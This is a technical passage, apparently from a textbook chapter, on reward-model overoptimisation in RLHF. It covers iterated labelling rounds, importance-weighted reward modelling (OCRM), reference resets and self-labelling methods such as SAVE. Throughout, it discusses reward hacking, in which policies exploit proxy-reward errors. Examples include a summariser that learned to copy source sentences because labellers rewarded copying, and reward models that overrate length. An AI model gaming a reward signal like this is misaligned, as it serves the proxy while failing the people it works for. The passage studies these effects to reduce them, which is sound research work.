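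Repeated rounds of labeling are still normal in production, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model for conversations with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta produced about one a month between January 2024 and April 2025, and annotators ranked new responses by how engaging they were. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests on users.

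The exception, version 12, shows that overoptimisation can occur even with regular new labels. On prompts from users, the reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released version 12, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

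### A controlled study of repeated rounds

These projects were building products and did not compare many versions of the procedure. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared many versions in a simulation. The policy was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, which the researchers first fine-tuned on example responses. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters.

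In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model supplied the preferences. A proxy reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) learned from these labels. The policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$). Wolf and colleagues ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

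They varied three decisions that a developer has to make in every round:

| Decision | Options | Result with the 70-million-parameter proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | All rounds pooled; the latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling was best, especially at 50–200 nats; the sample was slightly better than the latest round |
| Which reward models score the responses | The latest; the average of all scores; the lowest of all scores; one model with averaged parameters | No option clearly beat the latest model alone |
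| Where the policy starts | The SFT model; the previous policy; a blend of the previous policy's parameters before and after training | The SFT model was best; the blend improved steadily but remained behind; the previous policy did not recover from overoptimisation |

After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the SFT model. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences, with every method the researchers used to combine the data.

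Starting each round from the previous policy saves computation, but any damage from earlier rounds carries over. In these runs, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had also become less varied, so PPO had fewer alternatives to learn from. The KL penalty could not return the policy to the SFT model because it measured distance from the policy at the start of the current round. Restarting from the SFT model avoids these problems but limits how far the policy can improve, because it has to relearn the same things every round.

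Larger proxies changed some of these results. When the proxies had 160 million parameters, using the average or the lowest of all scores performed almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. Blending parameters also worked better than it had with smaller proxies.

### Why pooling beats the latest round alone

Most of the pool's advantage probably comes from having more data. By the fourth round, it contained 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options used 1,000 each. The fixed-size sample covered every round, like the pool, but was only slightly better than the latest round alone, so variety without extra data helped little. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, so each additional thousand should matter a great deal in this range.

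Older comparisons also remain relevant when each round starts from the SFT model. In the length example, a reward model trained only on responses of 250 to 350 words learns that shorter is better. A policy that starts again at 100 words would then produce even shorter and worse responses. If the training data also includes the earlier labels, a sufficiently flexible reward model can learn that quality rises with length and then falls.

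The coverage coefficient $C$ in the bound by Tang and colleagues indicates roughly how much pooling rounds can weaken the bound. If $k$ rounds contribute equally, the policy that wrote the latest responses supplies $1/k$ of the pool, so $C$ is at most $\sqrt{k}$, compared with 1 for the latest round alone. But the pool also has $k$ times as many comparisons. If the reward model's mean squared error is inversely proportional to their number, $\sqrt{E_{\text{train}}}$ shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, which cancels the increase in $C$ even in the worst case. Where responses from different rounds resemble each other, $C$ is smaller and pooling gives a tighter bound.

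### Why the gains shrink and some overoptimisation remains

Wolf and colleagues found that improvements became small after about three rounds. As the proxy's scores approach the gold scores, less error remains to correct. Each round also adds proportionally less to the pool. The second round doubles it, the third increases it by half and the fourth by a third. If the greatest possible improvement grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as Aouad and colleagues propose, these rounds raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 0.13, 0.07 and 0.05.

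Better policies also produce pairs of responses that are harder for human labellers to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of labellers' choices between the first model's responses, 70% between best-of-several samples and 67% between responses from RLHF models. At Meta, the share of pairs that annotators marked as "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on only 54.7% of these pairs, but on 80.7% of pairs where one response was significantly better.

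Some overoptimisation remains because the labels are always one policy behind. The reward model in round four learns from responses by the round-three policy, and then has to score whatever the round-four policy writes. This would stop being a problem if the process reached what theorists call a performatively stable point. Let $\pi[\phi]$ be the policy that results from training against a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The parameters $\phi_S$ are stable if

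$$\phi_S = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi[\phi_S]}(\phi)$$

The reward model is already the best fit to the responses it causes the policy to produce, so retraining it on them would not change it.

A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and the policy's responses change only gradually as the reward model changes. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks the last condition. The formula for the best policy shows how abruptly the responses can change. If the gap between two responses' scores changes by $\delta$, the odds between them change by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With their $\beta$ of 0.0001, a change of 0.001 multiplies the odds by about 22,000; with a $\beta$ of 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.01. A real training run stops well short of the best policy, and the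 process may still settle without the guarantee. A stronger KL penalty should make it more likely to settle, but with a smaller improvement per round.

### Do these results apply to large models?

The advice to pool data and restart training each round is fairly safe, because it matches what developers had already found to work. Anthropic mixed new comparisons with old ones and trained a new policy each time, and Meta started each new RLHF version of Llama 2 from the base model.

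The size of the effects is less likely to generalize. With only a thousand comparisons, extra labels probably helped more than they would help a developer who already has several hundred thousand. The policies also moved much further than most developers would allow. The gold score collapsed here at 200 nats, while Ziegler and colleagues held their style policies to 6 or 10. There is also little reason to expect gains to fade after three rounds in a large project, since Meta's reward models were still improving with more data after 14 batches, when *Llama 2* appeared.

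New rounds of labelling don't correct the mistakes that people make when they label, which simulated labels leave out. The summarisation policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained with continuous labels learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and labellers who mainly check for copying can work quickly. The labels were current and applied to the policy's own responses, but they rewarded something other than a good summary.

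### What new labels cost

As a rough estimate, if a comparison takes three minutes and labour costs $20 an hour, each label costs $1. The four rounds of Wolf and colleagues would cost $4,000 with human labellers. The 14 batches for Llama 2 would cost about $1.4 million and take 71,000 hours of work, not counting recruitment, training and quality checks. Later labels tend to be less informative and more expensive. The average example in Meta's data grew from about 550 tokens in the first batch to 1,000 in the last, partly because the company deliberately collected longer conversations.

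The delay may matter as much as the money. Meta's batches took 14 weeks to collect, and the character models needed about a month per version. A developer cannot shorten the delay by ordering all the labels in advance, because each round's responses do not exist until the previous round of training finishes.

Choosing the pairs more carefully can reduce the number of labels needed. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticises the usual procedure for relying on chance to produce informative responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter policy write 16 responses to each prompt. A set of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted the winner of every possible pair, and the researchers requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether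 a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative, the method selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral". Comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would have given the reward model almost no new information.

The team at Google DeepMind combined this with updating both models after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels for the SFT model's responses. At $1 a label, that would save $180,000. But a larger reward model supplied all the labels and also judged the results, so the same saving may not hold for human preferences.

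The method also depends on very fast labelling. Twenty thousand labels make about 310 batches, and each batch must be labelled before the policy can write the next. If each batch took people an hour, the process would take about 13 days of labelling around the clock. Asghari and colleagues also tested rounds of 25,600 labels, pooling the data and retraining from scratch each round, much as Anthropic had done. This needed far fewer pauses for labelling and still beat training on the SFT model's responses alone. Shorter rounds improve the results further, but each additional round requires training another reward model and policy from scratch.

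## Can old labels be reweighted to fit new outputs?

A developer who cannot wait for new labels can try reweighting the old ones. Importance weighting multiplies each pair's contribution to the reward model's loss by a number that reflects how relevant the pair is to the current policy. In the A and B example, it makes the few pairs of two B's count for more and the many pairs of two A's count for less.

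### Deriving the weight

Let $p_1(z)$ be the probability of drawing an item $z$ from an old distribution, and $p_i(z)$ its probability under a new one. For any loss $\ell(z)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_i}[\ell(z)] = \sum_z p_i(z)\,\ell(z) = \sum_z p_1(z)\,\frac{p_i(z)}{p_1(z)}\,\ell(z) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_1}[w(z)\,\ell(z)]$$

The ratio $w(z) = p_i(z)/p_1(z)$ is the importance weight. Weighting the old data by this ratio gives an average that estimates the one new data would have given.

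In reward modelling, each item is a labelled pair. Ackermann and colleagues write its probability as a product of four factors, so the weight for moving from the SFT model $\pi_1$ to the current policy $\pi_i$ is

$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

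The prompt's probability cancels because the prompts stay the same. The true probability that a person prefers one response to the other is unknown, but it also cancels because a person's verdict on two given texts does not depend on which model wrote them. The remaining factors are easy to compute by running both models over the stored text and multiplying the token probabilities.

As the number of old pairs grows, minimising the weighted loss yields a reward model that converges to the one that best fits the current policy's outputs. This corrects the inconsistency of ordinary reward modelling, which can converge to a different model. The correction works for language models because they give every response a probability above zero.

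### Why exact weights are too noisy

Suppose the developer in the A and B example has 1,000 labelled pairs, and training has raised the share of B responses from 10% to 80%.

| Kind of pair | Labelled pairs | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two A responses | 810 | 0.05 | 40 |
| One A, one B | 180 | 1.78 | 320 |
| Two B responses | 10 | 64 | 640 |

The totals match the policy's mix of 4%, 32% and 64%, so the correction works on average. But ten pairs now determine 64% of the loss. If labellers agreed as often as InstructGPT's contractors did, a second person would disagree with two or three of those ten labels.

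The effective sample size measures how much precision remains:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{41{,}531} \approx 24$$

The weighted average is roughly as noisy as an ordinary average over 24 pairs. At $1 a label, 24 new labels on the policy's own responses would give about the same precision for $24.

Exact weighting becomes impractical when the shift is larger. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that an accurate estimate generally takes about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples, where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the old. The two responses in a pair are independent draws, so their divergences add, and weighting takes about $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ pairs. That is about 160,000 pairs for a policy 6 nats from the SFT model and nearly 500 million for one at 10 nats. Ackermann and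 colleagues had 278,496 pairs, but they plotted results for policies as far as tens of nats away.

Reweighting also cannot add evidence that the dataset lacks. In the length example, exact weights would be largest for the labelled pairs closest to 150 words, where longer is still better, so the reward model would still overrate 300-word responses.

The effective sample size may not reveal such a gap. Suppose the SFT model wrote B only 1% of the time. A set of 1,000 pairs would then have about a 90% chance of containing no pair of two B's. In that case the effective sample size would be about 25, no worse than before, even though the missing pairs should carry 64% of the loss. The average weight is a better warning, because it should be close to 1 and here would be about 0.36.

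### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

The method that Ackermann and colleagues propose, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), applies these weights during RLHF. An exact version would retrain the reward model after every policy update, which would cost far too much. OCRM instead works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs in the usual way, then train the policy against it with PPO for 100,000 sampled responses.
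2. Compute each labelled pair's weight from the current policy and the SFT model, and retrain the reward model on the same pairs with these weights.
3. Make the current policy the new reference model for the KL penalty. The retrained reward model should be most accurate near this policy, so the penalty should hold training there.
4. Reset PPO's optimiser and the network that predicts average scores, since both were fitted to the old reward model. Train the policy for another 100,000 responses, and repeat from step 2 if desired.

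Shorter stages gave worse results, possibly because the reset network predicts poorly for its first 20,000 or so responses. On eight A100 GPUs, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for an ordinary PPO run of the same length.

To control the noise, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights, a technique the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira described in 2000. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the exact weights and 0 sets every weight to 1. With $\eta = 0.5$, the three weights in the example become 0.22, 1.33 and 8. The effective sample size rises from 24 to 250, but the pairs of two B's now account for 16% of the loss instead of 64%. Flattening therefore reduces noise but introduces some bias towards the old distribution.

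They combine this with relative weights, which compare the new distribution with a mixture of old and new:

$$w_{\alpha,\eta} = \left(\frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}\right)^{\eta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the quantity in brackets can never exceed 10, however large $w$ is.

The exponent $\eta$ is hard to choose because its best value depends on the size of the shift and the amount of data. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, instead fit one model for each of a range of exponents, from no weighting to full weighting, and use the data to choose how to average them. With enough data, the result predicts as well as the best possible average of those models. Their theory covers least-squares regression. A developer who applied the method to reward models would have to train one for each exponent.

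The theoretical guarantee for OCRM concerns exact weights. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the reward model fitted to $N$ weighted pairs and $\phi^*$ the best one for the current policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\tilde\phi) - \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\phi^*) \;\leq\; W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here $W$ is the largest weight and $C$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the model class can fit random noise in $N$ examples. Both terms in the brackets shrink as $N$ grows, so the reward model eventually becomes as good as the best model in the class.

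But the largest weight, $W$, multiplies the whole bound. With $W = 64$, keeping the second term as small as it would be without weights requires $64^2$, or about 4,100, times as many pairs. For long responses, $W$ can be extremely large. Flattening the weights makes $W$ small, but the reward model no longer converges to $\phi^*$, so the guarantee doesn't cover the flattened version, which is the one used on language models.

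Importance weights may also affect deep networks less than they affect simpler models. Byrd and Lipton (2018, *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*) found that these weights changed what a network learned early in training, but the effect faded if the network could fit all its training data. A network that already classifies every example correctly has little loss left to reweight. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small re-test that included image classifiers, reports the same pattern. Reward models may largely avoid this problem because developers usually train them for only one to three passes through the data.

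### Results

Ackermann and colleagues first tried exact weights on a toy problem, in which a response was a point in a square and the reward surface had many peaks. The reward model had only four hidden units, far too few to represent the whole surface. With ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell. When they reweighted the reward model every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. This is good evidence that reweighting can work when the old data still covers the region the policy moves into.

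The language-model experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, to label the pairs and evaluate the results. The policies summarised Reddit posts or answered short chatbot requests. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the gold model scored the policy's response higher than the dataset's reference response.

| Task and policy | SFT | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
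|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO in place of PPO) | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

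Only the first row's results are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points for PPO and OCRM. On that task, a rival method that retrained the reward model on synthetic labels reached 57.1%. Three stages of OCRM used the same number of training samples as PPO, so longer training doesn't explain the difference between them. A single run reached 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five.

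OCRM beat ordinary PPO or GRPO in every row, but by only about 3 points on the chatbot task. The largest gain, 28 points for Pythia 2.8B, comes largely from a weak baseline, since PPO did worse with this model than with the smaller Pythia 1B. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the KL penalty for either method.

The gold model had both produced the labels and judged the outputs, so a further test used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, for both. PPO scored 57.0%, OCRM with two stages 62.9%, and OCRM with three stages 70.4%. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular gold model, though neither test involved human judges.

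### Does the weighting cause the gain?

All the language-model experiments used an exponent of 0.001, which removes almost all of the weighting. The exponent alone turns a weight of 64 into about 1.004. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times as probable would get a weight of only 1.11, and the relative weights lower the maximum to about 1.002. In the A and B example, the pairs of two B's would make up 1.01% of the loss, compared with 1% without weights and 64% with exact weights.

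The weights can fall further than they can rise, but a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less probable would still get about 90% of full weight. Many labelled pairs probably get slightly less than full weight, since the policy has moved away from the model that generated them. Reducing all the weights by a similar factor has little effect on the fitted reward model, which depends mainly on how much the weights differ between pairs. Here they differ by around a tenth at most, unless the probabilities have changed even more drastically.

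Ackermann and colleagues suggest choosing the exponent so that it roughly averages the probability ratios over the tokens of a response. Their chatbot responses have 106 tokens, so a pair has 212. A true average would need an exponent of about 0.005, but they used a value about five times smaller.

The paper's ablation, which tested parts of the method separately, also suggests that most of the gain came from elsewhere. It used Pythia 1B on summaries, with a single seed.

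| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the optimiser and prediction network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the moved KL reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points that two-stage OCRM gained over PPO. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. Three-stage OCRM scored 4.2 points above the moved reference alone, so the retrained reward models may have contributed more there. Ackermann and colleagues don't report how long they trained the run with only the moved reference, so it is unclear which OCRM result to compare it with.

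Win rates also did not rise or fall steadily with the strength of the weighting. In another set of two-stage runs, with one run per setting, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. Plain PPO scored 64.4% in this set and 59.6% in the ablation, so differences of a few points between single runs mean little.

Retraining the reward model could help even if every weight were exactly 1. By the formula for the best policy, if each of $m$ stages reached its optimum and then became the next reference, the final policy would be

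$$\pi_{m+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \cdots + r_m(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the best policy for the average of the $m$ reward models under a penalty of $\beta/m$. Averaging may cancel some of the models' individual mistakes, although Wolf and colleagues found no clear benefit from averaging several models' scores when they used their smallest proxies. Comparing OCRM with the same procedure using unweighted retraining, over several seeds, would settle the matter, but Ackermann and colleagues did not run this comparison.

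### Why moving the reference might help

If the reward model never changes, the formula above reduces to a weaker penalty, $\beta/m$, for moving away from the original SFT model. A developer could get the same optimum by choosing a smaller $\beta$ at the start. But when Ackermann and colleagues lowered $\beta$ in ordinary PPO, the gold score improved but stayed below OCRM's. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the result also depends on the path training takes.

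A later paper with the same first author, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), tested the moved reference on its own, under the name "reference resets". It used the same summarisation task and gold model, with GRPO and an unchanged reward model. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did not improve, with a win rate of 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

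The Pythia 1B result is higher than three-stage OCRM's 73.6%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the later runs had a tuned $\beta$ and resets take many more gradient steps. Still, large gains on this task are possible without changing the reward model. On a chatbot task, resets did no better overall than an ordinary KL penalty. They did slightly better at 0.5 billion parameters, slightly worse at 1.5 billion and 3.6 points worse at 3 billion.

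Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the improvement to flat optima, where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly change its score. Sharp peaks in a learned reward are more likely to be errors, because similar responses there get very different scores. After each reset, the policy's gradient started large and shrank during training, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current outputs shrank with it. The policy had moved to responses that the old reward model scored more accurately.

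Resetting the reference may also help for reasons unrelated to reward-model errors. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which used resets in long training runs for reasoning, reports that without them the KL term may come to dominate the loss and stall learning. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixed reference can make learning extremely slow even when the reward is exactly right. In their example, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Training then raises the average reward by favouring merely decent responses, and the best one becomes so rare that the policy almost stops learning from it. Repeated resets allow a penalty strong enough to prevent this collapse at each stage, while still letting the policy move far from the starting model over many stages.

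OCRM may also help mainly by preventing a late decline. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a variant of GRPO finished at 21.0% on summaries with Pythia 1B, compared with 57.6% when OCRM was used. But the runs without OCRM had averaged 55.8% at their best point before declining, so a developer who stopped there would have obtained almost the same result. Recognising that point takes a reliable outside judge, so a method that avoids the decline is still useful. The OCRM figure again comes from one seed.

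### When the source probabilities are unknown

OCRM needs the probability of every labelled response under the model that wrote it. This was easy in the experiments because the researchers generated the pairs with their own SFT model. The requirement is a serious obstacle with public data such as Anthropic's HH comparisons, whose source models are not public. For the best-of-several batch, even the original model's probabilities would be wrong, because an early reward model selected which samples people saw.

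A classifier can estimate the ratio from samples alone. *Beyond IPS* (2026) does this for online advertising, where the systems that choose advertisements often leave no record of the probabilities. The classifier learns to tell which system produced an item, from equal numbers of examples of each. If $q(x,y)$ is its probability that a response came from the new policy, the estimated weight for that response is

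$$\hat w(x,y) = \frac{q(x,y)}{1 - q(x,y)}$$

In the A and B example, a perfect classifier would give a B response a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 8/9, of coming from the new policy. Dividing 8/9 by the remaining 1/9 gives the true ratio of 8, and multiplying the ratios for two B's gives 64. For a language model, estimating ratios this way would require new samples from the policy but no labels.

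Estimating the weights does not make them less extreme. When the policy has moved far, a good classifier can tell old and new responses apart almost perfectly, so the weights approach zero or infinity. *Beyond IPS* caps the largest weights and uses the effective sample size to check the overlap between old and new responses. This check depends on the classifier, which may miss differences that matter.

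Another approach tolerates some error in the source probabilities. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that remains consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. Doubly robust estimators typically start from a model's predictions for the new data and add a weighted average of its errors on the old data. The errors average out under any weights if the predictions are right, and the added term corrects wrong predictions if the weights are right. A developer using a public dataset could therefore use an approximate source model if the preference model was accurate. However, the developer can't rely on either model being correct when the source is unknown and the preference model has only old labels to learn from.

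## Can a reward model learn from unlabelled outputs?

Reweighting can only change how much each response that people have already compared counts. The policy generates new responses at every training step, and nobody has compared those. Several methods retrain the reward model on this unlabelled text. But training needs labels, and if the reward model supplies them itself, it is unclear where any new information comes from.

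Suppose the reward model gives response $y_1$ a probability $p$ of beating $y_2$, and the developer draws a label with exactly that probability. If retraining changes the prediction to $q$, the expected loss is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

This is smallest at $q = p$, the model's existing prediction, so on average training on the label doesn't change the model. Developers usually label the higher-scoring response as the winner instead, which only increases the model's confidence in its existing ranking. In the length example, the straight line scores a 300-word response above a 250-word one, even though the shorter response is better. Retraining with the longer response labelled as the winner makes the line steeper.

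More sophisticated methods have the same limit. In the length example, any peak at 150 words or more fits the labels, and unlabelled text alone cannot show which peak is right. Any improvement depends on assuming a link between quality and something the developer can observe without labels.

### Where new information could come from

One way to learn from unlabelled outputs assumes that the text itself has useful structure. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, before scoring it. Training on new, unlabelled responses might improve that representation, for example by placing paraphrases close together, so that what the model learned from the old labels applies to more of the new text.

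Training a reward model on its own confident labels assumes that those labels are usually right. Suppose the model has learned to prefer correct answers to wrong ones. In pairs where it can easily tell which answer is correct, that answer may also tend to explain its steps. Training on those pairs could teach the model to value explained steps, which would help where correctness is harder to judge. If the confident labels are wrong, training on them spreads the mistake to other pairs.

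The policy can also provide information about which outputs are right. If it answers a question ten times and seven answers agree, the common answer is more likely to be right than a random one. The policy's internal activations may hold other useful information, such as signs of uncertainty about a fact. Both sources draw on what the policy learned from its original training text, which the preference labels may not cover.

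Whether a reward model can learn from self-generated labels depends largely on the kind of mistakes they contain. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the model can still learn the overall pattern and become more accurate than its labels, as it does with noisy human choices. But if the labels are wrong because they always favor longer responses, the model learns that preference, and more data reinforces it.

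He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest form of confidence filtering in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a sixteenth of a large preference dataset, had it label the rest, and kept only the labels it gave with at least 80% confidence. After three rounds, the model's accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 68.8% to 84.2%, close to the 86.2% it reached with all the real labels. But the unlabelled pairs came from the same datasets as the labelled ones, so the experiment involved no shift caused by a changing policy. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) uses a similar loop and trains the policy only after the reward model has finished learning.

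### Reward Learning on Policy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) at Alibaba made an early attempt to use the trained policy's own outputs. They first ran ordinary RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 10,000 labelled pairs. They then sampled ten responses from the trained policy for each of 20,000 prompts and retrained the reward model on these samples and the labelled pairs, trying two ways of using the samples. Finally, they trained a new policy from the SFT model.

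Unsupervised multi-view learning makes no new labels. It treats two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same thing, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and adds a term to the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_M = -I(z_1; z_2) + D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(z\mid v_1)\,\|\,p(z\mid v_2)\big)$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the representations of the two responses, $I$ is the information they share, and $D_{\mathrm{SKL}}$ is the average of the KL divergences in both directions. The term trains the model to keep what the responses have in common and discard the rest, such as differences in wording. This is an odd objective for a reward model, which has to detect differences in quality between responses to the same prompt. The labelled pairs in the same loss presumably stop it from discarding too much.

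Synthetic preference generation creates new labels from agreement between samples. A smaller language model groups ten responses to each prompt by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, its highest-scoring member becomes the winner, and a random response from another group becomes the loser. Otherwise the method skips the prompt. It kept a request for synonyms of "tenacious", where 70% of the responses agreed, and skipped a question about which fruit to add to a fruit salad, where only 20% did. The method therefore produces the fewest labels for open-ended prompts, where preference data is most needed.

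Lang and colleagues used language models to simulate human judges and measured how often these judges preferred each policy's response to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table covers the 805 prompts of the AlpacaFarm benchmark.

| Source of the synthetic labels | Accuracy of the labels | Win rate of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | – | 46.8% |
| The policy judges two responses | 52% | 46.0% |
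| The reward model scores two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
| Agreement among ten responses, no threshold | 55% | 48.7% |
| Agreement among ten responses, with the threshold | 59% | 50.2% |

Multi-view learning reached 49.1%. In a separate test with human preference data and human judges, PPO scored 55.1%, multi-view learning 56.5% and synthetic preferences 57.4%.

The gains are plausible but small. The best method beat PPO by 3.4 points, or about 27 prompts. Labelling pairs with the reward model's own scores gave 2.1 of those points, so agreement between samples accounts for at most 1.3. The best synthetic labels were only 9 points better than chance. The winning responses also averaged 510 characters, compared with 449 for the losing ones. This could teach a reward model to overrate length, and the win rates might not reveal the problem if the judges share that bias.

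### How SAVE grades the policy's responses

Lang and colleagues retrained the reward model once, whereas Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update it at every step of policy training so that it keeps up with changes in the policy. Their method, SAVE, starts with a reward model already trained on preference pairs and adds a small extra output, the value head, which takes only the prompt as input and predicts the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. SAVE uses this prediction, $V(x)$, as the anchor that separates better responses from worse ones.

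Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts. The reward model scores them, and subtracting the anchor gives each response an advantage, $a(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$.
2. A filter removes responses too close to the anchor. It keeps a response if $\sigma(|a|)$ is at least a threshold $\mu$, which falls as training proceeds.
3. The remaining responses split into a better set $Y^+$, at or above the anchor, and a worse set $Y^-$, below it. If either set is empty, the method drops the prompt.
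4. The reward model learns to move the better set above the anchor and the worse set below it. The value head learns to predict the average score of all 16 responses.
5. The updated reward model scores the same responses again, and these scores train the policy.

In the main experiments, the threshold starts at 0.75, which requires a distance of at least 1.10 points from the anchor. The required distance falls to 0.51 a quarter of the way through training. From halfway on it is zero, so the filter keeps everything and the method relies on the anchor alone.

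The loss for one prompt has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{+} = -\frac{1}{|Y^+|}\sum_{y\in Y^+}\log\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{V(x)}+\sum_{y'\in Y^+}e^{r(x,y')}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{-} = -\log\frac{e^{V(x)}}{e^{V(x)}+\sum_{y\in Y^-}e^{r(x,y)}}$$

Suppose the anchor is 5 and four responses score 7, 6.5, 5.2 and 3. Early in training, the filter drops the 5.2. The loss then pushes the 3 down and the 6.5 up, but the 7 slightly down, because $\mathcal{L}_+$ is smallest when all the better responses have equal scores. Besides sharpening the existing ranking, SAVE therefore assumes that responses on the same side of the anchor are about equally good.

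Wang, Wu and colleagues also describe the procedure as a min-max game:

$$\min_{\text{reward model}}\;\max_{\text{policy}}\;\big[\,\text{reward model's loss} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\big]$$

In this reading, the policy searches for responses that the reward model handles badly, and the reward model learns from them. The policy's actual goal is a high score, though, so the reading needs an argument that raising the score also raises the reward model's loss. They prove this under three conditions:

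- Each policy update increases the reward model's squared error on the policy's responses.
- The reward model's loss rises at least in proportion to that error.
- The KL penalty does not outweigh the rise.

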